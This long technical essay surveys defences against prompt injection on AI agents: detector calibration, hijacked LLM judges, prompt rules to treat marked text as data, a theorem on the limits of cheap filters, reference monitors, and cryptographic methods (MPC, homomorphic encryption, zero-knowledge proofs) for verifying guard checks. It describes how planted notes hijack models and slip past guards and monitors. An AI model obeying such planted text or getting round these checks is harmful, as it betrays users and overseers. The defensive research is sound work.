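Calibration doesn't solve the problem. To set the cutoff, Yao and colleagues took n clean articles, scored each by how unsure the model was, and used the score at position

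⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where α is the target rate of false alarms. With 100 articles and a target of 5%, that is the 96th score. This does give a guarantee: on average, a new clean article of the same kind sets off the alarm at most 5% of the time. But no hijacked article enters the calculation, so it guarantees nothing about misses. When the researchers kept the test articles fixed and redrew the 100 calibration articles, the share of plain-note hijacks that gpt-6-luna's alarm missed mostly ranged from 24% to 64%.

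A second opinion from a similar model was no better. When the note claimed certainty and hijacked one language model, a second language model also chose the attacker's topic 99% to 100% of the time. Two judges that vote can therefore fail together, so an operator cannot multiply their error rates as if they were independent. Jev 1.14, a system built only to choose between options, agreed with the hijacked models 10% to 12% of the time, so a different kind of model may give a better second opinion.

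Rules in the prompt worked best. Yao and colleagues put markers around the article and told the model to treat everything between them as data. The note that claimed certainty succeeded on 1% to 3% of articles when these rules were in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer. On gpt-6-luna, it succeeded on 33% of articles when the same rules came after the question. The researchers did not test guards, but a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" is also a text classifier, so its operator has good reason to run the same test.

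### A theorem about cheap filters

Better training may improve all of these rates. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, no filter that uses little compute can be reliable for every model.

Let t be the time a model takes per token. There is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that, for any model and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there exist a modified model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it. The modified model responds to these harmful prompts as the original would to an open harmful request, and almost always responds to ordinary prompts exactly as the original does. No filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε can tell the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones much better than by guessing.

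The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, which extra machines cannot speed up. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that such puzzles exist. The filter's designer may query the model during training, but the filter cannot access the model's weights when it is in use. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for any filter that runs in polynomial time, a far larger class. Those versions rest on weaker assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

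Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its weights. If every input needed a second model of the same size, screening would roughly double the computation needed to read it. Anthropic's cascade, by comparison, adds around 1% to the computation.

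That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Because ε may be well below 1, t^ε can be far smaller than t. If ε were one half and a model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would exclude only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. The theorem also describes how running times grow, so it does not show whether a guard a tenth of the model's size is too small. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, explains that the theorem leaves open whether a filter as strong as the model would be reliable, and that inputs designed for such a filter might still fool it.

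We can also infer little about average performance from a worst-case theorem. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, the modified model is built for the proof, and the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts. That history is a reason to distrust anyone who promises a filter that uses little compute and works for every model, but not to prefer a detector that catches 2% of AgentDojo's attacks to one that catches 82%.

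Filters also make attacks harder, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to find a text that works. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

### Limits on what the agent may do

David C advises developers to focus on deterministic safeguards, which limit the agent's actions whatever text it has read. One is a *reference monitor*, an ordinary program that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. In the fake library page example, if the user had asked only for help with a Python error, a monitor whose policy allowed only that task would block any payment, even if the guard had classified the page as safe.

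Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested monitors on 13 tasks with two small open models. The strictest monitor allowed only what the user's request authorised. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and this monitor let the attack through in 1.3% and 7.7%. A detector combined with markings around untrusted text did worse on the smaller model, which followed the attacker's instructions in 12% of episodes, but better on the larger one, which never followed them.

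Those attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. Every defence based on prompts and detectors failed in all episodes. The strictest monitor still let some attack through in 23% of episodes, but never a severe one, such as running a system command or changing a machine's settings. The attacks that got through were harmful uses of permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report the user had requested or a phishing link in an authorised email. A monitor cannot stop these because the actions themselves are allowed.

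How many attacks a monitor stops depends heavily on its policy. Of 33 attack variants that worked without a defence, a monitor with simple checks on each call's details would have let 18 through, one with more careful checks 6, and the strictest only 1.

A monitor needs no extra model call, so it adds very little delay, but it can block useful work. In the simulation, the strictest monitor reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 98%. Aljumaily and colleagues cite CaMeL, a more elaborate system that plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When Aljumaily and colleagues added a detector to their own monitor, the success rate of single attacks fell from 4% to 0.3%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell to 93%, and the result against the fully obedient model did not change.

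## Can several parties check an input that none of them may read?

A hospital might want an outside firm's guard to screen incoming messages without showing the firm any patient's details, while the firm might want to keep its guard's weights secret. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets them run the guard together and learn only the verdict. This hides the text only from the firm doing the check, so if the hospital's agent runs on a cloud company's model, that company still reads every message.

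### Adding and multiplying shares

Most MPC systems for language models use *secret sharing*. The user splits each number in the input into random pieces, called shares, and gives one to each party. Real systems use very large numbers, but this example uses arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap around at 101, so 108 counts as 7. To share x = 7 between two servers, the user picks a random number, say 60, gives it to the first server, and gives 48 to the second, because 60 + 48 = 108. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 100. The user splits y = 5 in the same way, into 30 and 76.

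The servers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, because each server adds its own shares. The first server gets 60 + 30 = 90 and the second gets 48 + 76 = 124, which counts as 23. These add up to 113, which counts as 12, the sum of 7 and 5. The servers can also multiply a shared number by a public one without exchanging messages.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product (60 + 48) × (30 + 76) contains terms such as 60 × 76, and neither server knows both factors. The servers get around this with a *multiplication triple*, which someone prepares before the input arrives. It consists of two random numbers and their product, here a = 3, b = 9 and c = 27, all split into shares. The servers then reveal to each other x − a = 4 and y − b = −4. Because a and b are random, these differences give away nothing about x and y. The product follows from

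xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

which is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35.

In practice no server sees the 3, the 9 or the 27. Suppose the shares are 50 and 54 for a, 20 and 90 for b, and 80 and 48 for c. The first server computes 80 + 4 × 20 − 4 × 50 − 16 = −56, which counts as 45. The second leaves out the −16 and computes 48 + 4 × 90 − 4 × 54 = 192, which counts as 91. Their results add up to 136, which counts as 35, so the servers now hold shares of the product and can use them in the next step. They must never reuse the triple, because if they masked two inputs with the same a, anyone could subtract the two revealed values and learn the difference between the inputs.

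### Rounds of messages

The servers can reveal the masked values for a million independent multiplications in a single message, but a multiplication that uses the result of an earlier one requires another exchange. The number of message rounds therefore depends on the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, so even a huge matrix multiplication takes only one round.

Comparisons need much longer chains. To find out whether a shared number is negative, the servers in *CryptPEFT* (2025) first convert it into shares of its individual bits, which requires working out the carries from one bit to the next. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, needs comparisons throughout. Its softmax step, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, finds the largest score in each row and then computes exponentials and a division. Its activation functions use different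 formulas for different ranges of input, so comparisons are needed to select the right one. The servers also have to rescale numbers after multiplying them, because they store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places.

Newer systems shorten these chains with *function secret sharing*. A dealer prepares a pair of keys for each comparison, and each server applies its key to a masked value without communicating with the other. This requires fewer messages but a large amount of prepared data. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on SIGMA, a 2024 two-server system of this kind. On BERT-base, a small language model of 110 million parameters, the non-linear steps and their helper operations took 56% of SIGMA's running time and 42% of FuseFSS's. Without encryption, matrix multiplications take most of the time.

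Non-linear steps seem to take up a smaller share of the running time in larger models. FuseFSS speeds up the same kinds of steps in BERT-base and Llama-3.1-8B, but on inputs of 64 tokens it took 27% less time than SIGMA on BERT-base and only 15% less on Llama-3.1-8B.

The delay is again the computing time, plus the number of rounds times the round-trip time, plus the data divided by the bandwidth. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base on 128 tokens in 1.1 seconds over a connection much faster than most networks. They projected 3.4 seconds for a network with a 0.5-millisecond round trip and 9.9 seconds for a slower network with a 4-millisecond round trip. These projections imply about 1,100 rounds for the 12 layers of BERT-base. The same calculation gives about 2,200 for the 24 layers of BERT-large, so each layer takes about 93 rounds.

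At that rate, a guard with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers would need about 3,000 rounds. This is an estimate, since Llama's layers differ somewhat from BERT's. Faster processors would not shorten the delay from the messages alone, which would be 3 seconds per check and 1 minute for a task of 20 checks if a round trip took 1 millisecond. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, it would be 2.5 minutes per check and 50 minutes for the task.

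### Trusting the servers

A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may also send false messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running transformers on hidden data. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 protect against malicious ones.

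That is a serious gap for checking inputs. Suppose the guard outputs a score that is split into shares among the servers, and a positive score means "safe". A dishonest server can make an unsafe text pass by adding a large number to its own share, which raises the score by the same amount, even though the server never learns the score itself. The user then receives a wrong verdict with no sign of tampering.

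The usual defence is to attach a tag to every shared number, equal to the number multiplied by a secret key that no server knows. If the key is 10, the tag for 35 is 350, which is 47 modulo 101. A server that changes the 35 to 36 must also raise the tag by 10, and without the key it has about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the right change. Real systems use keys so large that a guess will almost never succeed. But the servers have to carry the tags through the whole computation, which adds a lot of work.

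Tags do not keep the input secret if the servers collude. Two servers that pool their shares, 60 and 48, recover the 7. The dealer could also tell one server that a = 3, and that server could then add the revealed difference of 4 to learn that x = 7. Customers can choose competing companies and write penalties into the contracts, but they cannot verify mathematically that nobody has colluded.

A customer who acts as one of the two parties doesn't need to worry about collusion between them, but has to do half of the computing and exchange gigabytes of data with the other party. If the guard's weights are public and the customer owns a suitable GPU, running the guard unencrypted on that GPU is far simpler.

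### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the text and sends it to a single server, which runs the guard on the encrypted text and returns the result for the user to decrypt. The user doesn't have to trust a second company. The exchange takes only one round trip, so a distant server is hardly slower than a near one.

The computation itself is much slower. Most of these systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add and multiply them. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. When that capacity runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by *bootstrapping*, which takes a lot of computation. CKKS also has no comparison operation, so the server approximates comparisons and other non-linear steps with polynomials.

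*MOAI* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B processes a single token under homomorphic encryption, the large matrix multiplications outside the attention heads take about 76% of each layer's GPU time and bootstrapping takes about 14%. If the parties instead computed on secret shares and the weights were public, they could do the same multiplications without exchanging messages, so the two methods have quite different bottlenecks.

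In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the published experiment closest to the reference check. They used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, on encrypted prompts padded to 2,048 tokens, half the length of the reference input. After one pass through the model, the server compares the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token, so the guard does not have to write anything. Across this guard and two others, the encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones 99.7% of the time.

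The guard in this experiment protects an encrypted chatbot from jailbreaks, and the server cannot read the guard's verdict either. It therefore combines the chatbot's answer Y and a standard refusal R into

response = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

where g is the encrypted verdict, close to 1 for "safe" and close to 0 for "unsafe". Since g is never exactly 0, a trace of a blocked answer would remain in the response, and a user could recover it after decryption. The server adds the noise to drown it out.

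Min and colleagues report that the guard added no delay, but only because the chatbot was encrypted too. The guard ran at the same time on a second GPU and finished its check before the chatbot finished its 200-token answer. An unencrypted agent would finish its answer long before the guard finished checking. The guard also makes the same mistakes when encrypted. On average across six kinds of jailbreak, the guard let 38.7% of the attacks through.

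### Seconds per forward pass

A guard that answers yes or no needs only one *forward pass*, a single run of the input through all the layers of the model. Many published times are per generated token, and only the time for the first token matters for a guard.

The table shows how long several systems take with models of roughly the reference guard's size. Das and colleagues collected the figures for the first three.

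| System | Who computes | Model and input | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | LLaMA-7B | 164 s per token after the first | Fast local network |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two servers and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 23–38 s per pass | Excludes preparing 255–419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties | LLaMA-7B | 832 s per token | No GPU |
| Themis (2026) | One server, homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 366 s per pass | One H100 GPU |
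| FuseFSS (2026) | Two servers and a dealer | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s per pass | Excludes preparing 160 GB of keys |

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Themis in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. On the same GPU and input, Themis was 4.5 times faster than THOR, an earlier way of packing numbers into ciphertexts. THOR took almost 28 minutes.

Much of the drop from PUMA's 164 seconds to FuseFSS's 10.6 comes from using GPUs and from leaving out the preparation time. SIGMA took 12.5 seconds when Ma and colleagues ran it on their own hardware with the same 64 tokens, so the improvement since 2024 in this comparison is 15%.

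Das and colleagues found such problems throughout the field. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they reviewed, only one could be compared directly, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. The systems rely on different trust assumptions, simplify the model to different degrees, and include different overheads in their reported figures. None of the headline speed-ups came from better cryptography alone. The largest model in the review to run under full encryption or secret sharing has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, apart from one design that uses only part of its network for each token.

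Times averaged over batches cause the most confusion. NEXUS, a system based on homomorphic encryption, takes 52 seconds per token when it processes 32 queries together, but a user with a single query waits about 28 minutes. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports 1.61 seconds per token and describes this as 127 times faster than PUMA. That time is an average over an input of about 1,000 tokens, so the whole input takes about 27 minutes, and the per-token figure doesn't show how long a user would wait for a verdict.

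A large LLM judge is even less practical than a guard. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that SIGMA's method would take about 2 minutes per pass and require 1.4 terabytes of keys, while PUMA's would take 27 minutes per token. A judge that explains its verdict writes hundreds of tokens, so even the faster method would take hours.

### Using hidden tokens to check the servers

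MPC alone does not show the user that the servers ran the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that adds little computation. The user hides a few test tokens in the text and checks what the model does with them. This works because the servers cannot read the input.

The method, *logit fingerprinting*, uses the model's logits, the scores it assigns to each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A trusted party runs the model in advance on many three-token sequences and publishes the logits. The user picks one sequence at random, scatters its tokens through the input as test tokens, and sets the attention mask so that they and the real text cannot influence each other. The user then compares the logits returned at the test positions with the published ones.

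Even small changes to a model were easy to detect. When Pal and colleagues repeated a run with different batch sizes, rounding shifted the logits by a total of at most 10.9. A single step of fine-tuning shifted them by at least 471, and storing the weights at 8-bit precision shifted them by at least 3,499. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separates honest runs from all the substitutions they tried. With the three test tokens hidden among 100 tokens of real text, a cheating server would have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing their positions.

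A server can still save work by skipping part of the input. If it drops a random half of the tokens, it keeps all three test tokens about one time in eight. If it drops a single token out of 131, the user notices only 2% of the time. To detect skipping, the second version of the protocol adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens. A small predictor trained to recognise these patterns then checks the model's output at every position. A server that skipped a position would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of producing the right pattern there.

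But the predictor is only about 99% accurate, and the user is supposed to reject the result after a single mismatch. If errors at different positions were independent, the user would reject an honest server 72% of the time on 128 tokens, and almost always on 4,096. The errors may well cluster, which would lower these rates, and the user could tolerate a few mismatches, though that would weaken the check. As designed, the method falls far short of the near-certainty of a zero-knowledge proof. It also fails if all the servers collude, because they can then read the input and find the test tokens.

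Pal and colleagues describe the second protocol as about 15 times faster than the best proof system. With SIGMA as the underlying MPC system, the protocol took 22.1 seconds for one pass of Llama-2-7B on 131 tokens. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 369.7 seconds to prove a pass on 128 tokens. Checking the result took 0.17 seconds with the protocol and 1.24 seconds with zkLLM.

The advantage probably holds only when the servers are close together. For a network with a 60-millisecond round trip and 305 megabits per second, the reported time is 22.2 seconds, hardly more than on a local network. But SIGMA exchanges about 12 gigabytes per pass with a model of this size. Sending that much data at that speed would take more than 5 minutes, and thousands of message rounds would add about 3 minutes, so the proof would be faster.

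The 15-fold figure also does not cover proof systems newer than zkLLM, because Pal and colleagues did not test any. To beat their protocol on a local network, a newer system would have to prove the same pass in less than 22 seconds, about 17 times faster than zkLLM did.

### The reference check on hidden text

Nobody has published a time for an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads 4,096 tokens under MPC, so the figures here are estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, FuseFSS took 6.2 seconds for 16 tokens, 7.7 for 32 and 10.6 for 64. These times fit a straight line:

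seconds = 4.7 + 0.092 × tokens

The line gives 381 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or a little over 6 minutes. The true time would be longer, because attention compares every token with the ones before it, and the work this takes grows with the square of the length.

The amount of data grows in the same way. For GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the traffic that Ma and colleagues measured closely follows

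gigabytes = 0.0052 × tokens + 0.000007 × tokens²

The second term's share of the traffic rises from 15% at 128 tokens to about 85% at 4,096. Llama-3.1-8B has seven times as many attention heads as GPT-2, counted over all layers. If the second term grows in proportion to the number of heads, attention alone would produce about 840 gigabytes. Scaling up SIGMA's 12 gigabytes for the remaining steps adds roughly 360, so each server would send 1.2 terabytes in total. Sending that over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take 16 minutes.

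The table adds these delays together. The prices cover only GPU computing time, at $2.50 an hour. The estimate for homomorphic encryption is Themis's time for 128 tokens multiplied by 32. This may be too high, because longer inputs can make better use of the space in each ciphertext.

| Method | One check | 20 checks in sequence | GPU price of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without encryption | 0.2 s | 4 s | 0.28 cents |
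| Two servers, 1 ms apart | at least 22 minutes | at least 7.5 hours | about $11 |
| Two servers, 50 ms apart | at least 25 minutes | at least 8 hours | about $11 |
| One server, homomorphic encryption | about 3 hours | about 65 hours | about $160 |

With two servers, network traffic would cost more than the GPUs. By the same straight-line method, each check would need about 6.6 terabytes of keys, which the dealer has to deliver to the servers and can never reuse. The servers would also send each other 2.4 terabytes, bringing the total to 9 terabytes. At 1 cent per gigabyte, that traffic would cost $90 per check, or $1,800 for the task.

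Splitting the page into 32 windows of 128 tokens, with a separate pair of servers for each window, would cut the computing time to about 16 seconds, and the whole check would take about half a minute. Twenty such checks would still take about 10 minutes. Even shorter windows would still be too slow, since 16 tokens took 6.2 seconds and the limit is half a second per check.

Only much smaller models, such as BERT-tiny, come close to being fast enough for interactive use. BERT-tiny has about 4 million parameters and two layers, and it processed 128 tokens in 0.043 seconds under FuseFSS. At 93 rounds of communication per layer, a network round trip of 1 millisecond would add about 0.19 seconds, so checking 20 messages of that length one after another would take about 5 seconds. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, it would take more than 3 minutes. BERT-tiny is also less accurate than larger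 models. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative 80% of the time, compared with 92.5% for BERT-large. Planted instructions are probably harder to recognise than opinions about films.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, faced a similar choice for a system that scores confidential grant applications, in which applicants might hide instructions to the model. Bicakci chose to run the language model in a trusted execution environment because MPC and homomorphic encryption were impractical for now. Bicakci suggested that the cryptographic methods might still be useful for small steps such as adding up the scores. Pal and colleagues put the overhead of trusted execution hardware at 5% to 10% for language models, which would add about 0.02 seconds to the reference check.

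## Can a proof show that the check was really run, and how long does proving take?

A zero-knowledge proof can show a customer that the operator ran the guard, without the customer having to trust a chip maker or trust several companies not to collude. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) sets out the statement such a proof must establish. For a guard, the statement is that the model whose weights match the published commitment C produces the verdict y when given the token sequence x. The verifier needs C, x, y and the proof, but not the weights.

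The customer should get C from the model's publisher or compute it from public weights, because an operator who supplies C can commit to a guard that always answers "safe". The sequence x has to include the guard's instructions as well as the page, or the operator could add a hidden line that tells the guard to approve everything. The customer also has to compare the page in x with the page the agent read, and to ask for a proof for every page, since the operator could otherwise run the guard on only some of them.

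A valid proof doesn't show when the guard ran. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof establishes that the prover holds a correct record of the computation, not which machine did the work. An operator who recreates the record afterwards saves no computing time, but a guard that runs an hour after the agent has bought a fake licence key can't prevent the purchase. The agent therefore has to wait for the proof before acting, unless the customer accepts finding out later that a check was skipped.

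### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

The prover first commits to the guard's weights. It encodes them with an error-correcting code, which produces a longer list of numbers. Two different sets of weights give lists that differ in about half of their entries. The prover then hashes small pieces of the list, using a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different pieces with the same fingerprint. The prover hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left. This last fingerprint is the commitment C.

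Later, the prover can reveal any piece of the list together with the few fingerprints that connect it to C, and the verifier can recompute C from them. If the prover had changed even one weight, about half of the list would differ, so a modest number of random checks would almost certainly expose the change.

The next step is to replace the guard's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so a total depends on the order in which the GPU adds the numbers, and that order can change with the batch size. Because a proof needs exactly one right answer, Solberg converts a model's weights and the inputs to its matrix multiplications to integers from −127 to 127, and fixes every rounding rule in advance.

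The numbers in Sable wrap around at a prime of about 2.1 billion, as the shares in the MPC example wrapped around at 101. If a total exceeded the prime and wrapped around to a small number, a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong result as correct, so the design has to keep every value in a range that prevents this.

### Checking a huge sum in a few rounds

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums of products. *Sumcheck*, a protocol from 1992, lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Take the function

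f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 9 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up over y but leaves x open, and sends f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 7X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for X and checks that 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and puts it in for X. The result is 29, so the prover now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 29.
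3. The prover sends f(4, Y) = 8 + 13Y. The verifier checks that 8 + 21 = 29.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 6, and gets 8 + 13 × 6 = 86. Computing f(4, 6) directly also gives 86, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had claimed 10, it would need a first message whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 8X + 1. At X = 4 this gives 33, while the true line gives 29. The prover then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the verifier's last calculation will show that it is false. The prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks the point where a false line crosses the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2 × 10³⁷ possibilities.

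Any table of numbers can replace f. The formula above is the only one of its kind that gives 0, 1, 2 and 6 at the four corners. A table with a million entries needs a formula with 20 variables, and therefore 20 rounds.

To check a matrix multiplication, the verifier uses one random combination of all the entries in the result, which reduces the claim to a single sum. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, and proving the result takes only some tens of millions more. Matrix multiplications therefore take little extra computation to prove, even though they take most of the time when a model runs normally.

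In a real proof, the verifier cannot do the last calculation alone because it involves the hidden weights. The prover supplies the value and shows that it is consistent with the commitment. A zero-knowledge system also masks the value so that it reveals nothing about the weights.

### Looking up what sumcheck cannot compute

Sumcheck deals only with addition and multiplication. For exponentials and activation functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Suppose that the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and that the prover has used the values 2, 5 and 2. The prover first commits to how often it used each entry, here 2, 1 and 0 times. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

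1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7)

With Z = 10, both sides are 0.45. If the prover had used a 3, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 3), and the two sides would be equal at only a few values of Z at most, whatever counts had been fixed in advance. To look up an input-output pair, the prover first uses a random multiplier to combine the two into one number.

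The prover can also use a table to prove that it rounded correctly. To show that 43 ÷ 8 rounds to 5, it calculates 43 + 4 − 8 × 5 = 7 and looks up 7 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. The wrong answers 4 and 6 would give 15 and −1, which are not in the table.

*Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) divides the work on models such as Llama in the same way, with sumcheck for the linear layers and lookups for softmax and normalisation. The proof needs many lookups because the model rounds at almost every step. Sable's proof for a 32-billion-parameter model reading 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups. Nearly all of the proving time goes to these lookups, the commitments to intermediate results and the checks that connect them.

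### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocol described above, the verifier has to send a random number after each of the prover's messages. A Sable proof needs about half a million of these numbers, so a live exchange over a network would take hours. Instead, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time by recomputing the hashes.

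A dishonest prover can now retry in private, changing a message slightly each time until the hash is one that lets a false proof pass. Each attempt must therefore have a very small chance of success. In Sable the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁰³, or 1 in 10³¹. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, the prover would have about a 1 in 9 trillion chance of having found a false proof that passes.

### How far proving times have fallen

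In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU to prove one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,048 tokens. The same GPU could have run the model without a proof in about 0.4 seconds, so proving took nearly 2,000 times as long. Pal and colleagues measured 369.7 seconds for zkLLM with a model half that size and a sixteenth as many tokens, which suggests that proving time depended mostly on the size of the model.

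Proving on central processors was slower still. Solberg reports that *zkGPT*, a 2025 system that Qu, Sun and colleagues designed to prove language models more efficiently, took about 22 seconds on 16 cores for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses another 2025 preprint, which gave 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on one core. At that rate the reference check would take a week.

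Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. The table uses Solberg's comparison, which divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens and gives the result in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Two of the models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the comparison counts only those parameters.

| System | Model and input | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
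|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 16.2 billion in use, 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion, 4 inputs of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 253.1 s | 0.48 |
| Sable (2026) | 3.3 billion in use, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

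On one input of 4,096 tokens, Sable took about 1/44 of zkLLM's time per parameter and token. Some of this speedup comes from Sable's newer GPU, which has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's A100 and runs them faster. Better methods therefore account for a factor of at most about 12. Sable also saves work because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, but this probably explains little of the speedup, since FlashProve reaches a similar rate with proofs that are.

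The measure can be misleading, as the last row shows. That model uses a tenth as many parameters per token as the dense model with 32.5 billion parameters, but its proof took almost as long, partly because the prover still has to commit to all 30.5 billion weights.

### A high throughput and a long wait

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets users confirm which model answered them, in case a routing service has substituted a cheaper one or an attacker has tampered with the reply. The test model was the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

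FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens each. That averages about 9 seconds per input, but nobody receives a proof until the whole batch is done. The user then has to download 18.8 megabytes and spend about 17 seconds checking the proof on 24 processor threads. A single thread takes 21 seconds, so more cores would hardly help.

The prover also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but it can reuse that commitment for roughly 16 million requests before the operator has to make a new one. Checking a page of 4,096 tokens takes four requests, so one commitment covers about 200,000 tasks of 20 reference checks each. The limit exists because each proof opens a little of the hidden data, and the masking can compensate for only a limited amount.

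In Sable, a proof for one input of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Batching four inputs into one proof lowers the cost to 4.4 cents each but raises the wait to 253 seconds. An agent that reads its pages one after another can't fill a batch on its own, so the operator would have to combine its pages with other users' pages.

Sable takes 397.5 seconds to produce a proof for a single input of 16,384 tokens, over 50% longer than for four separate inputs with the same total number of tokens, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Splitting a long page into windows therefore makes proving faster.

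### What each proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token and shows that the committed model ranks it highest after a given window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if an operator cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply. These gaps would matter for a chatbot or a judge that explains its reasoning, but a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" needs a proof of only one token. The window limit is a bigger problem, because the reference page would need four windows and so four proofs.

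Anthropic and its collaborators also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code could still differ. Nobody has formally checked the prover. A faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak data that the proof is supposed to hide.

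A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including every token, the random sampling and the point where the model stopped. It hides much less, because it reveals parts of the computation to the verifier. Each proof also exposes 153 random positions in each encoded column of weights, so someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the weights. An agent that runs 20 checks per task would produce that many proofs in 950 tasks.

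This leak does no harm for an open guard such as Llama Guard, since anyone can download the weights, and the customer who verifies the proof has already seen the page. The lack of zero knowledge does matter when an operator wants to save money by batching. Everyone who verifies a Sable batch needs to see all the inputs in it, so one customer's emails can't go in the same batch as another's.

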